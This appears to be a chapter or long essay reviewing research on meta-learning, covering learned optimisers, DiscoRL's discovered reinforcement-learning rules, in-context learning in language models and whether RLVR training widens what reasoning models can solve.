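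Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* why learned optimisers often fail late in a long run. Small errors add up, so the later steps are the most likely to go wrong. But every practice run starts from random weights, so the optimiser is trained far more on the early steps. To correct this, they save a network at its lowest loss and sometimes resume from there. They also train the optimiser to imitate a hand-designed one at first, because starting with the hardest stages can make its training collapse.

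With this training, Celo2 beat AdamW on every task tested. It also beat Muon on two language models, with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better on one with 1.3 billion. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) reported a learned optimiser that was trained on runs of 160 steps and still worked on language tasks after 100,000 steps. The old problems of high computing demands and instability have thus become much smaller, though the best hand-designed rules remain hard to beat on large models.

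### How DiscoRL discovered a learning rule

An optimiser only determines how to follow a gradient. In reinforcement learning, the designer must also decide what the agent should learn from each reward. In DQN, the method behind DeepMind's early Atari programs, the agent predicts how much reward each action will eventually bring. It then adjusts each prediction towards the reward it received plus the value it predicts for the next situation. People worked out such rules over decades of trial and error.

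*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used an outer loop to find a learning rule by training on toy environments, and agents that used the rule learned to play Atari games to some extent. DiscoRL, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, applied the idea on a much larger scale. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) outlines how it works.

A population of agents plays many different games. Each agent chooses actions and also produces extra predictions with no predefined meaning. All the agents share a separate neural network, the meta-network, which takes their actions, rewards and predictions as input. It outputs targets for each agent's action probabilities and predictions, and the agent adjusts its weights to match them more closely. The meta-network's weights are random at first, so its early targets are useless.

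After the agents have made some updates, the software measures how well they play. It then works backwards through the updates to find how a small change to the meta-network would have improved the agents' later rewards. This is the same kind of calculation as the outer gradient in the one-weight example, but it changes the rule instead of the starting point. The software combines the results from all the agents, adjusts the meta-network and continues. Occasionally it replaces an agent with an untrained one, so the rule has to work throughout an agent's training.

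When discovery ends, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch. The extra predictions contained information about upcoming events, such as large rewards or changes in how varied the agent's choices were.

Oh and colleagues trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections it had not trained on: ProcGen, whose arcade games generate new levels automatically, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in 3D worlds. They then added both collections to the training games to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon exploration game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They report that DiscoRL beat or matched the leading methods on several demanding benchmarks. The rules performed well in games outside their training, including games with very different screens and controls.

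Performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the training games, and with the total amount of experience. Disco103 was trained on more games than Disco57, including harder ones, so comparing the two doesn't show how much variety alone contributed. But the improvement fits the results for Harlow's monkeys and the Adaptive Agent, which both learned new tasks better after more varied practice.

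Discovering the learning rules took a lot of computation. Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version.

### New tests of the rule in 2026

Gaspard tried to replace the human-designed games with random ones. In each, one untrained neural network determines what every action does and others determine the reward. GREMLIN, a learning rule trained on 16 such games, was much better than the random rule it started as. On four random games not used in training, agents using GREMLIN closed 96 per cent of the gap between random play and DQN.

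Gaspard then trained small agents on six human-designed games. The table gives average scores over five agents after four million steps, and higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
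| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six, so some of what it learned from practice on random games carried over. But it did worse than DQN on all of them. This may be because its practice games gave a reward at every step and always lasted 128 steps, while in Acrobot an agent has to build up momentum for some time before its actions bring any benefit. The gap may also reflect too little training, since Gaspard carried out only one discovery run, with a small budget.

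Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six games, and on Breakout it did barely better than the untrained rule. The last four games in the table are Atari games from Disco103's training set. During that training, however, its agents were large networks that took the screen as input and played for 20 to 200 million steps, whereas Gaspard's small agents read the console's memory and stopped much sooner. How well a learning rule works can therefore depend on the kind of agent that uses it, as well as on the tasks.

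Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in another unfamiliar setting, where an agent's partner is learning too. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when they paired the trained agent with the initial version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before any training, so the agent had not become better at working with that original partner. After eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a standard hand-designed method, both with its usual partner and with unfamiliar ones.

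Others now have language models rewrite the code of a learning algorithm. In *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed changes to three standard algorithms, and short training runs filtered out the bad ones. Scores improved on all 26 task-algorithm pairs, by a median of 32 to 84 per cent depending on the algorithm, but the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6 per cent when the search started from strong public code. The search chose each winner from five finalists by its results in three full training runs, which favours lucky candidates, so the smallest gains may not be real. Most searches aimed at a single task, which makes them closer to tuning than to learning to learn. But some of the resulting programs helped on other tasks, and people can read the programs, unlike DiscoRL's network.

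### Telling stored knowledge from a better method

*Towards learning-to-learn* (Lansdell and Kording, 2018) distinguishes learning the structure that a family of tasks shares from learning to optimise, which means acquiring an efficient learning rule. For example, knowing what eyes and noses look like helps someone learn to recognise a new animal species but not learn a language, while a better way of correcting mistakes could help with both.

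Raghu and colleagues tested how much a system relies on stored knowledge by preventing it from adjusting its weights on new tasks. If it does just as well, it was relying mostly on what its weights already stored. Researchers can also remove the stored knowledge by giving the learned rule to a new network with random weights. DiscoRL's new agents have never seen a game, so any advantage over agents with a standard rule must come from the rule. Likewise, the tiny images used to train Celo2 contain no information about English, so its success with a language model can't come from facts about language.

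A single experiment could measure both by crossing two kinds of starting weights with two kinds of rule. Suppose four learners get the same practice on a new task and then have these invented scores:

| | Standard rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 20 | 35 |
| Pretrained weights | 60 | 70 |

The stored knowledge adds 35 to 40 points here, and the better rule adds 10 to 15. The researchers could then repeat the comparison on tasks less and less like the training tasks to see how much of each advantage remains.

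The separation is not perfect, as Lansdell and Kording acknowledge. A learning rule can contain assumptions about its tasks, such as how soon a reward tends to follow a good action. GREMLIN's rule was nearly as good as DQN on new random games and clearly worse on human-designed ones, although every agent started from random weights. The no-free-lunch theorem would lead one to expect this difference.

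By Chollet's definition, a learned rule is a better candidate for an increase in intelligence than a learned starting point, because it improves learning without giving the agent knowledge of any particular game. But a better rule doesn't necessarily make learning fast by human standards. MAML's network could sort new photographs after one to five examples of each category, provided they resembled the photographs it was trained on. DiscoRL's rule works across a far wider range of tasks, but each agent used to discover it played for at least 20 million steps.

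## Language models that learn from examples in their input

DiscoRL's agents need millions of steps of play to learn a game, but a language model can sometimes pick up a task from two examples. Suppose its input is:

> c!a.t → cat, b/i-r.d → bird, h.o!u-s/e →

A good model continues with "house", even without an instruction to remove the punctuation. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so the improvement lasts only while the examples remain in the input.

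### Pretraining as the outer loop

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection taken largely from the web, without the sets of few-shot tasks that MAML uses. But ordinary text often repeats a pattern, such as a column of sums or a list of words with their translations. A model that picks up the pattern predicts the rest of the list better, so this training indirectly rewards learning from examples.

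Brown and colleagues described pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. They compared their approach to RL², whose network also learned new tasks through changes in its activity while its weights were frozen. Researchers chose the training tasks for RL², whereas GPT-3's tasks came from whatever people had written.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports tests of GPT-3 with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in its input, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, it scored 64.3, 68.0 and 71.2 per cent. GPT-3 therefore achieved most of its score without examples, and adding them raised it by at most 6.9 points. The small gain makes sense, because one quiz question rarely helps with the next. With examples, GPT-3 removed stray symbols from words correctly about 67 per cent of the time, but restored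 words spelled backwards only 0.4 per cent of the time. On most tasks, larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did.

### Finding a known task or learning a new one

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives a different sort of prompt: "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". The right answer is "dog", but neither example gives any information about "chien". The model must have learned the word's meaning during pretraining, and the examples only show that the task is to translate from French.

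On one account, the examples in all in-context learning help the model locate a task it has already learned. On the rival account, the model runs a learning procedure on the examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that this procedure resembles gradient descent in the network's activity, so the examples would have much the same effect as fine-tuning (training a model's weights further on a particular task). Their evidence is that in-context learning and fine-tuning behave similarly in several ways on real tasks. But different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, as with Harlow's monkeys and Medin's simulation.

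The difference matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence because a model that locates a stored task is mostly using prior knowledge, while one that learns the task from three examples is acquiring a skill very efficiently. Brown and colleagues described a spectrum between the two, with translation near the stored end and tasks such as using newly invented words near the learned end. They added that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either.

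### Random and flipped labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether wrong examples make a language model's answers worse, as they should if the model learns from its examples. It tested six models, each used in two ways, on 26 sets of questions. A typical prompt had 16 examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". Assigning the labels at random usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

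Other changes reduced scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most comparisons, and replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the models chose answers in the usual way. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed, which favours the first account.

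But random labels contradict one another, so they contain no rule to learn. A good learner might reasonably ignore them and use the ordinary meaning of "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a better test by consistently reversing the labels, so that every favourable review was labelled "negative". They still scored the answers by the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50 per cent.

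The scores of small models hardly changed. The original GPT-3's score fell to about chance, while that of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, which means it usually followed the new rule. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no relevant meaning. Small models did much worse with these labels, but large ones did only slightly worse. In a test of judging whether one sentence implies another, versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion weights scored near chance, while the version with 540 billion scored well above it.

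Training PaLM to follow instructions made it better at learning new rules, such as which inputs to label "foo" and which to label "bar". It also made PaLM rely more on what words normally mean, so the model became worse at following reversed labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon, two families of openly available models, usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones.

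Large models can therefore learn a new rule from examples, though earlier knowledge makes some rules easier to learn than others. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the theory, describes in-context learning as still poorly understood. It attributes the often contradictory results to differences in experimental settings, which is one reason theorists study simpler systems.

### Small transformers that learn a formula

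Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so it is hard to be sure that a test task is new to the model. Garg and colleagues avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on mathematical tasks. In each task, a hidden rule multiplies every number in a list by its own coefficient and adds the results. For example, the prompt might show that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 2, and the model must then predict the result for (2, 5). The coefficients must be 3 and 2, so the answer is 16.

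The actual lists had 20 numbers each, and the transformer had to work out a new set of 20 coefficients from each prompt. It did almost as well as least squares, the best possible method for this problem. After 20 examples, least squares had no error and the transformer had an error of 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. After 40 examples, the transformer's error was 0.0006.

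The transformer must have been calculating its answers from the examples, because memory can't explain this result. It had seen 32 million sets of coefficients during training, but even the closest of them would have given an error of about 0.2. Another transformer, trained on only 10,000 sets, did about as well, although its best stored match would have given an error of 0.5. The method also worked reasonably well when the researchers added noise to the examples, although the training examples had none.

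GPT-3 can do something similar, although nobody trained it on such problems. According to *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023), it matched a standard statistical method on simple regression problems. When several problems appeared in the same prompt, it also improved from one to the next, apparently because the earlier problems changed which rules it treated as likely. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, so it both learned each problem and learned to learn from the prompt alone.

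### The Bayesian account

The small transformers are examples of a more general principle. If training rewards a network for accurate predictions across a task distribution, the best it can do is to predict as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian starts with a probability for each possible task, called the prior, and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. The prediction is an average of what the tasks imply, weighted as follows:

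weight of a task ∝ its frequency in training × how well it fits the examples

When the examples contain random noise with variance σ², the fit is exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the sum of the task's squared errors on the examples.

Suppose training includes only two rules, "multiply by 0.5" and "multiply by 1", equally often, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. The test uses a new rule, "multiply by 2", and every example has an input of 1 and an output of 2. The squared errors of the two known rules are 2.25 and 1 on each example. After one example their fits are 0.011 and 0.135, so "multiply by 1" gets 92 per cent of the weight and the estimated multiplier is 0.96.

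A different Bayesian might assume that the multiplier can be any number and follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a variance of 1. The best estimate is then (sum of input × output) / (0.25 + sum of input²). This method is called ridge regression.

| Examples seen | Estimate with a prior of two rules | Estimate with a prior of all rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.95 |

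However many examples it sees, the first predictor can never get closer to 2 than an estimate of 1, because its prior rules out anything higher. It is still the best possible predictor for the tasks it was trained on.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, work out this account mathematically for a simplified transformer. They divide its error into two parts. One is the gap between the network and the ideal Bayesian predictor, which depends on the amount of pretraining and the length of the prompts. The other is uncertainty about the task itself, which no predictor could avoid. A few examples remove most of the uncertainty about which type of task it is.

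### How many training tasks are enough

On the Bayesian account, a network trained on a limited set of tasks should fail on new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by varying the number of rules in training. Their tasks were like Garg's, but with lists of eight numbers, up to 16 examples and some noise.

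With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the first predictor in the table. It did very well on those rules and badly on new ones. As the number of training rules grew, it came closer to ridge regression, which can handle any rule of this kind. The effect of training longer on the same rules changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Longer training moved the transformer towards the predictor that knows only the training rules when their number was below the threshold, and towards ridge regression when it was above, which made the transformer better at new rules.

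Beyond the threshold, the transformer no longer matched the best possible predictor for its training tasks. It was slightly less accurate on those tasks, but it could handle rules that were not in its training data. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

The threshold also rose slowly, roughly doubling each time the lists doubled in length, from 8 numbers to 16 and then to 32, even though the number of rules needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in ordinary text, so their figures don't translate into a threshold for language models.

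*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* found a similar threshold with images. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. A transformer trained on few tasks memorised them and gained nothing from examples in its input. When trained on more tasks, it used the examples to identify which known task it was facing. With at least 8,192 training tasks and a large enough network, it could learn new tasks from the examples.

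The transformer could then learn to classify pictures of clothing as well as a transformer that had been trained on clothing. After 99 examples, it classified 62 per cent of the clothing correctly, compared with 51 per cent for ordinary gradient descent and 48 per cent for MAML. On small colour photographs it got only 19 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, but gradient descent did no better. The transformer had learned a procedure that was fairly general but not powerful.

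The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number, and a thousand varied tasks may teach a model more than a million similar ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a direction in a ten-dimensional space and trained transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did well everywhere, even on tasks in the direction opposite the fixed one. An ideal Bayesian predictor would have failed outside the training region, because its prior excludes those directions.

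This is extrapolation, but less than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94 per cent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given one, and every test rule was still a linear formula. Narrow training also helped the specialised transformers beat least squares on rules from their own region when they had few examples, much as the slot-machine networks trained on linked payout rates did better on linked machines.

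Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that a network whose training favours a specialised method learns a general one first because the general method is a simpler approximation of the specialised one. They studied kernel regression, a learning technique simple enough for them to predict its progress mathematically. As the training data grew, the model first learned the average of the training tasks, then something close to the general method, and finally the individual tasks. Its performance on new tasks improved and then declined.

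In experiments with transformers, Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed memorisation without adding tasks by making the training tasks match a bell-curve distribution more closely. The number of tasks may therefore matter mainly because a larger sample better represents the whole family of tasks.

Raventós and colleagues had trained some of their networks four times as long to check whether they needed more training, and those above the threshold showed no sign of returning to the specialised method. On Turnbull and Simon's account, memorisation might still come after far more training than anyone has tried. I find their explanation plausible, but the experiments so far can't rule out a lasting difference between networks on the two sides of the threshold.

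### Practice at combining words

People can combine familiar words in new ways, an ability called systematic generalisation. A child who knows "jump", "jump twice" and "skip" will understand "skip twice" without having heard it before. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability and so can't be good models of the mind.

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni answered with a network trained by meta-learning. Irie and Lake explain the method in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice* (2024). Each training episode gives words new meanings. The network might see that "skip" means A, "jump" means B and "jump twice" means BB, and then have to work out that "skip twice" means AA. The meanings change in the next episode, so memorising them doesn't help. Over many episodes, the outer loop adjusts the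 weights so that the network gets better at combining the meanings it has just been given.

Lake and Baroni also compared the network with people learning invented words. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were not perfectly systematic and used shortcuts that depart from strict rules. Networks trained by meta-learning matched the variety of people's answers better than purely rule-based models did. This weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since a network can be systematic in roughly the way people are, but it doesn't show that people acquire the ability in the same way. Griffiths and colleagues also note that small changes, such as misspellings, can still affect language models in unexpected ways.

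Irie and Lake argue that earlier networks failed to generalise systematically because they had neither an incentive to do so nor a chance to practise. They make the same argument about forgetting. When a network learns one task and then another, ordinary training rewards it only for its performance on the current task, so it has no incentive to retain the first. Meta-learning can instead reward it for remembering both tasks at the end.

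This arguably makes the problem easier than the one people face. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that although the test problem was new to the inner loop, the outer loop had already trained on many problems of the same form. The network had learned to combine new words because its designers had chosen that ability and built thousands of exercises for it.

The same issue came up in a debate over a proposal by Marcel Binz and colleagues to use meta-learning as a general way to model human thought. One attraction is that a trained network can approximate Bayesian predictions that would be too laborious to calculate exactly. Critics replied that a learner first has to know what to learn, and in these models the designer decides that. Adding another learning loop to choose the goal wouldn't solve the problem, because something would have to set that loop's goal too.

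For people, evolution may have set the outermost goal, and everyday life may supply much of the practice. Children constantly hear familiar words in new combinations and benefit from understanding them. Irie and Lake leave open whether natural environments provide the right incentives and practice. GPT-3 is a partial answer to the critics, since nobody designed exercises for most of what it can learn in context. But it was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

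### In-context learning compared with fine-tuning

Many developers can choose between putting examples in a model's input and fine-tuning its weights on them. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods using artificial languages that no model could have seen in pretraining. A small grammar produced the strings in each language. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same strings by each method, then checked whether each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single error.

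With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model to a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In-context learning varied much more, with model families averaging from 0.59 to 0.78 when given up to 32 examples. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar stayed the same, and worked worst with symbols the models had rarely seen in pretraining. Changing the symbols would not affect a procedure that learned only from the pattern, so in-context learning still seems to depend partly on familiarity with the material.

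Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the grammar after training. Both methods then did about equally well, but only on the language closest to the original. The models tested are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may be better at learning in context.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), a controlled study, tested whether models could apply invented information in new ways. Because the information was invented, models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. They often generalised surprisingly narrowly after fine-tuning, and in some cases did better when the same information was in their input. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since this one tested the use of new information and the other tested recognising a grammar.

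The 2025 study also combined the two methods. The researchers gave a model the information in its input, had it draw inferences, and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on this larger set generalised better and no longer needed the original information in their input.

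## Training language models to check and redirect their reasoning

Developers now train language models to work through a problem at length in writing before answering, usually by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. Models trained this way often check their steps, drop approaches that aren't working and break a problem into parts. These habits are similar to those Palincsar and Brown taught weak readers.

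### How a right-or-wrong signal can teach checking

In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model makes several separate attempts at each problem, often eight. Each attempt contains some reasoning and a final answer, and earns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software then compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

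If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the weights to make text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely.

Rewarding right answers also makes checking more common if attempts that include a check are right more often, even though checking itself isn't rewarded. But this method can't strengthen a habit the model never shows, and if all eight attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model can't learn from comparing them.

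Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a related algorithm to train two small open models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' writing: verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

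The two models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent. Before training, Qwen had already shown all four habits more often than Llama, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights. As Qwen's scores rose, it verified and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either.

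To find out whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on worked examples of the habits written by a stronger model. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level or beyond. Examples with no reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35 per cent, so writing longer answers was not enough. When the examples showed the habits but every solution was wrong, Llama improved just as much as it did with correct solutions.

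This is learning to learn, because the earlier lesson changed how much the model gained from the same later practice. The wrong solutions can't have helped by giving it the right answers, but they could still have taught it how to search for solutions in Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues therefore tried more general material, giving Llama extra pretraining on mathematical text rich in the four habits. It then improved about as much as Qwen, while similar text with few of the habits helped little. However, the later practice and the test still used Countdown, so the study doesn't show that the habits would help a model learn anything else.

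### Reliability or new ability

A model whose score doubles may be solving problems that were previously beyond it. Or it may be solving more consistently the ones it used to get right occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independent attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

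pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems. After reinforcement learning, it has a 60 per cent chance on each of six and no chance on the other four.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 34 | 58 |
| 8 | 57 | 60 |
| 16 | 81 | 60 |
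| 64 | 99.9 | 60 |

The trained model is far ahead on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this swap in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using models with up to 32 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

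| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Training on solutions written by a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

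Yue and colleagues' results were less clear-cut with a different algorithm, Reinforce++. The trained model solved 28.0 per cent of the test problems in one attempt and 69.7 per cent within 256 attempts, and the second figure was slightly higher than the base model's. Training a model to be more reliable therefore does not always narrow the range of problems it can solve. They also left open whether much longer training, or training in which a model acts and receives feedback over several turns, would give a different result.

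Pass@k has its own limits. A high pass@256 may be of little practical use, because someone still has to work out which of the 256 answers is right. The attempts are independent, so the measure doesn't show whether a model can learn from a failed one. With a large k, it can also miss gains in reliability, which are real improvements. A student who goes from solving one problem in ten to solving three in ten has benefited from the course, even if she could already have found every solution with enough attempts.

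### Problems the base model never solved

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is to find problems that a base model always fails and train it to solve them. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming notation for the solutions, so that neither could have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-weight Qwen model never succeeded in 128 attempts.

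Ordinary right-or-wrong training failed, as expected, because no program passed every test, so there was nothing to reward. Sun and colleagues began instead by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, and only later required it to pass them all. For about 450 training steps after the change, fewer than 1 per cent of programs did so. Then the model's performance rose suddenly, and it eventually solved the whole family of problems.

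Another way to prepare the model was to train it on other puzzles first. Training on recognising colour patterns allowed it to learn the target family, which also involved finding patterns. Training on reading the colours as numbers didn't allow this, although those puzzles were about equally hard. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected this result, since only the first kind of training shared much with the target. On a harder family, the model stayed at zero even with partial credit.

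Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model practised with features such as moving containers and gravity separately. When tested on new combinations of these features, it succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with almost never before training. But its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat the same path forever.

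*OMEGA* (2025), which studied mathematics, also found almost no progress on problems that required a new strategy. Models in the study that improved at two separate skills often could not combine them. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a program can include both pieces of code, whereas a mathematics problem may require a new idea to connect the two skills.

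### When practice teaches a model to combine skills

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned functions such as f and g separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to calculate f(g(x)), which it had not practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, reinforcement learning did not improve models that had seen no worked examples of linked parts, even though they could do each part. Models that had seen examples with two linked parts learned to solve chains of three to five.

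Qu's explanation is that a model needs to produce a complete solution at least occasionally to improve. In experiments with three small language models, some versions performed every step reliably but failed to improve because they never combined the steps during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to then produce large gains.

Once a model can combine skills, practice can extend this ability to longer problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent when trained on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy rose from 58 to 78 per cent.

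Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had more control over what their models already knew because they trained small ones from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable within this range but did not improve their pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only sometimes, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. A solution counted only if every step was right, so guessing can't explain the gain.

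The same study tested whether models could transfer a skill to a new setting with the same underlying logic, such as a story about teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over when the new setting had made up none or 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. When it had made up 1 per cent, reinforcement learning succeeded even on the longest problems. The examples in that 1 per cent had only two operations each, so the models seem to have needed the vocabulary of the setting more than practice at reasoning about it.

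### Gains hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems to see whether this happens. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model could solve.

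Chance would produce some of this movement. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has about a 23 per cent chance of being solved within 256, so it could count as unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next. A second experiment provides better evidence, because Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight practice attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their version of the training penalises wrong attempts even when there is no right one to compare them with, so the model can still learn from these problems.

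They attribute the losses to standard training focusing mostly on problems that no longer need it. If a model gets one attempt in eight right, it is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More practice on that problem can't expand the range of problems the model solves, but it does make its answers less varied. On two of the tests, quadrupling the length of training raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

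The training method they designed to avoid this raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on a 2025 mathematics competition, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger tests, it roughly preserved the base model's range without extending it. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the losses are avoidable than that the gains are large.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, also found that training on hard problems does most to widen the range of problems a model can solve, but that too much of it makes the model forget how to solve easier ones. When they trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, performance improved most on the easy ones. The researchers suggest that forgetting explains much of the disagreement. Gains are visible on unfamiliar puzzles, where a model has few existing successes to lose, but forgetting can conceal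 gains in mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily.

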